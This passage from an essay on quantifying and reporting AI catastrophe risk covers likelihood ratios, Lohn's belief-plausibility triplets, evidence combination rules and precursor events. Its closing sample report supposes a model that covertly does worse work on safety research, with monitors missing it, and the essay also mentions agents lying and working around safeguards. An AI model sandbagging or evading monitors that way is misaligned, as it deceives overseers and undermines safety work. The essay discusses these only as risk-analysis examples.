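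The forecaster's underlying mistake was to choose each Bayes factor by how much weight the consideration seemed to deserve. The factor for the superforecasters' low estimate should compare how probable that estimate would be if catastrophe were coming with how probable it would be if it weren't. If superforecasters would give a low estimate in either case, the factor is close to 1.

The forecaster's new method also doesn't give a likelihood ratio that other people can use, because the ratio it implies depends on the starting estimate. The method takes a weighted average of the forecaster's own estimate, now 42.2%, and the superforecasters' 0.88% for 2050, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters. The result is 17.4%, which is equivalent to updating the forecaster's own estimate by a ratio of 0.29. For someone whose own estimate was 10%, the implied ratio would be 0.43.

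The two headline figures, 3.38% and 17.4%, are also misleading about what happened during the year. The odds rose sixfold, mostly because the method changed. The forecaster's estimate before any adjustment rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Readers who saw only the headline figures could easily think the year's news about AI was five times as strong as the forecaster judged it to be.

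### Belief and Plausibility

A different proposal is to replace the single probability with two numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that one probability mixes uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger source for AI catastrophe.

Lohn illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides: one has a star and two are blank. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star, so the direct evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which he calls the Belief in a star. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

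Lohn writes an expert's opinion about catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and they give:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Very different triplets can produce the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both say 25%, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing.

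Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group, whose triplets could in principle be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. These give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, but the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe and differ only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

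To combine two experts, Lohn multiplies each entry in one triplet by each entry in the other. The product of two C's, or of a C and an I, counts towards catastrophe. N works the same way. Two I's count as ignorance, and a C with an N counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Lohn shows that the result of combining their estimates depends greatly on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

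| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |

Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them.

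A high Plausibility also needs careful handling, because it can reflect ignorance alone. Someone who knows nothing has the triplet [0, 0, 1], which gives a Plausibility of 100% to catastrophe and 100% to no catastrophe. Lohn suggests that alarmingly large values might motivate stronger policies, but a reporter who published only the figure for catastrophe would make a lack of knowledge look like evidence of danger.

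### Whether the combination counts a shared prior twice

The 4.2% in the second row is suspiciously low, given that neither expert's probability was below 15%. When the triplets contain no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' odds, here 0.176 and 0.25, which gives odds of 0.044, or a probability of 4.2%. This is the same calculation as upco, which counted the engineers' low prior twice.

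Lohn notes that in Bayesian terms, ignorance acts as a uniform prior of 50%. If both experts began at 50%, the 4.2% is correct, because each then found evidence against catastrophe, and two independent pieces of such evidence should lower the probability more than either does alone. But few people start out thinking that an AI catastrophe is as likely as not. If the experts shared some other prior, the correct combination divides the product of their odds by the prior odds once, as it did for Jane and James.

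| Prior the experts shared | First expert's ratio | Second expert's ratio | Correct combination | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 25 | 81% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 28% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The rule counts a shared prior twice when it is applied to ordinary probabilities. If that prior is 1%, both experts have found strong evidence of catastrophe, yet the rule gives a reassuring result.

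The table assumes that the experts have independent evidence. For two people who have read the same papers on AI risk, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which with equal weights averages their log-odds. For 15% and 20% this gives about 17%, a sensible summary if they differ only in how they interpret the same material. Experts' evidence usually overlaps only in part, so neither method is quite right.

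The fault lies more in the inputs than in Dempster's rule. If a triplet describes only the evidence, with no prior mixed in, readers can use the rule to combine it with their own prior. A reader's prior is a triplet with no ignorance, and working through the products gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × (C + I) / (N + I)

The last factor is a likelihood ratio, equal to the Plausibility of catastrophe divided by the Plausibility of no catastrophe. The two triplets that both gave 25% have very different ratios. For [0.25, 0.75, 0] the ratio is 1/3, so the evidence counts against catastrophe. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it is almost exactly 1, so the reader's probability should barely change. The hypothetical triplets for the sceptics and the concerned group have ratios of 0.5 and 1. These ratios differ by a factor of 2, whereas the odds that Lohn's formula gives for the same triplets differ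 by a factor of 333.

Lohn's two extra questions could therefore help separate evidence from priors, provided experts consider only the evidence when answering. An expert who calls the evidence against catastrophe strong because catastrophes are rare is counting the prior as evidence.

### When rival views predict the same present

All these methods assume there is evidence to report. A 2026 essay argues that there may be almost none for unprecedented catastrophes. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give roughly the same value based on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it. The essay argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is "non-canonical".

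Suppose one person thinks advanced AI will deceive its developers and then destroy humanity, and another thinks institutions will keep it under control. Both views can explain everything that has happened so far. Another year without catastrophe would also fit both, because the first view predicts disaster only once AI is far more capable. If the two views make the history of AI equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and everyone's posterior equals their prior. A person's P(doom) then reflects only which view they find natural, not evidence about the world.

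New evidence may not close the gap either. Suppose a new model finds many security flaws in software. Someone using one framework may see this as a step towards disaster, while someone using the other may see it as a step towards safer software. If people read a large share of the evidence in opposite ways, as in the polarisation results, the gap can grow and shrink for a very long time.

The essay also raises a problem of definition. Many people define existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite record can show that a loss is permanent. Two analysts who write precise tests for that definition may measure different events. This problem is a good reason to avoid vague definitions, but it matters less for narrower outcomes such as the death of 10% of humanity within five years.

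One critic replied that there is far more evidence than the essay suggests. Aliens who had never experienced a meteor strike could still use physics to predict what would happen if they saw a Moon-sized object heading for their planet. Similarly, arguments about AI risk depend on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and people can check many of them. An ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from the world as it is today.

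The essay's reply is that the aliens agree on the mechanism, whereas people who disagree about AI dispute the mechanism. More data helps only if it favors one rival view over another. If someone can change a theory's claims about the present without changing its prediction of catastrophe, then the theory's success in predicting the present is not evidence about catastrophe.

The answer is right only about theories that make the same predictions, for which the ratio is 1. A theory that someone has revised to fit the past doesn't deserve the same credit as one that predicted it. The groups in the 2023 study also disagreed about the near future. The concerned group gave an 80% probability that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the sceptics gave 10%. The likelihood ratio of the concerned group's view to the sceptics' will be 8 if the government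 introduces the requirement by then, and about 0.2 if it doesn't.

The same example also supports the essay. The median participant in each group said a testing requirement wouldn't change their estimate of existential risk. The result could show which group understands AI policy better, and a reader might then trust that group more on other questions, but it wouldn't directly show whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

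As a remedy, the essay proposes that rivals agree on precursors, which are observable events that both sides expect before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. The two sides must also agree in advance which way each result should shift their views. The results can then bring those views closer together, even if the catastrophe never occurs.

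The 2023 study shows how hard such events are to find. Participants spent weeks looking, and the best they found was the evaluators' test for dangerous abilities. If the test had found such abilities, most sceptics would have become more worried. Some concerned participants would have too, but others would have been reassured that the evaluators could catch the problem in time. Rivals may need to split an event like this into parts, for example by asking separately whether the abilities exist and whether evaluators found them before release. They should also record the likelihood ratio they would assign to each result, because two people can agree on the direction while one assigns a ratio of 1.1 and the other 10.

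In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra sees science as the usual way to reach this kind of agreement. People may never agree on priors, but scientific norms help them agree on "where the giant likelihood ratios lie". She worries that the process is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged, and AI is changing much faster than the climate.

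Cotra still thinks a useful consensus is possible. People once argued about whether developers would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision. Developers have now done all three. Researchers have also seen thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. These observations don't settle whether a catastrophe is coming, but some theories predicted them better than others did, so their combined likelihood ratio is unlikely to be exactly 1.

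### A sample report

A hypothetical finding illustrates how a report could use likelihood ratios. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model does worse work on some safety research without the model disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completes about 10% of the graded items when the developer describes the work as safety research and about 16% when it is described as research on making AI more capable.

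Dividing 16 by 10 gives 1.6, but this only compares two completion rates. To give a likelihood ratio, the report has to begin by stating two hypotheses:

- **Lasting problem:** at the end of 2028, at least one leading developer's best model still covertly does worse work on safety research, despite efforts to prevent it.
- **No lasting problem:** at the end of 2028, no leading developer's best model does this.

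These cover every possibility, and people will eventually be able to check which is true, at least if the tests are good enough.

The report should then describe all the relevant evidence, including any that weakens the case. Suppose the developer's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful actions. But an earlier model showed no such gap, and the drop was largest on tasks that raised ethical doubts for the model, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, where an open refusal might have been right. The developer didn't find the exact cause.

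Two analysts might assess this evidence as follows. The probabilities are purely illustrative.

| | Probability of the finding if the problem lasts | Probability of the finding if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Second analyst | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |

The first analyst thinks a lasting problem would have to be one that training strengthens and monitors miss, and that the developer found such a problem. The second thinks the model was caught between ethical doubts and pressure to complete its tasks. On this view, developers could solve the problem by letting models refuse openly, so the finding is almost as probable if they solve it as if they don't. Each analyst gives one likelihood ratio for the whole finding, because multiplying separate ratios for the gap, the missed detections and the growth during training would count the same behaviour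 several times.

Readers can then find the row closest to their own prior for a lasting problem.

| Prior | Posterior with a ratio of 1.25 | Posterior with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% |

The report could conclude: "If your ratio is between 1.25 and 3, you should now be more worried about a lasting problem. If your prior was 10% or less, you should still think it at most 25% likely." It could also give the lowest prior that would justify a particular decision. A company that would pay for extra checks at a probability of 20% should do so if its prior was at least 7.7% with a ratio of 3, or at least 16.7% with a ratio of 1.25.

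The condition on the ratio matters because some readers may think that a model's reluctance to help others evade monitors suggests good values, and that models with good values are easier to correct. Their ratio could be below 1, in which case the finding should make them less worried. They and the first analyst would have to discuss what the model was doing, since no choice of prior would resolve their disagreement.

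The sample report is about a lasting problem with safety research and doesn't give a ratio for existential catastrophe. Suppose a reader thinks a catastrophe has a 20% probability if the problem lasts and 2% if it doesn't, and that the finding bears on catastrophe only through this problem. With the first analyst's ratio of 3, the odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of 1.2 if the reader's prior for a lasting problem was 1%, 1.8 if it was 10%, and 1.5 if it was 50%. The finding therefore has no single ratio for catastrophe, even among readers who differ only in that prior. A reporter can avoid this difficulty by giving the ratio for the narrower hypothesis and leaving readers to work out what it implies for catastrophe.
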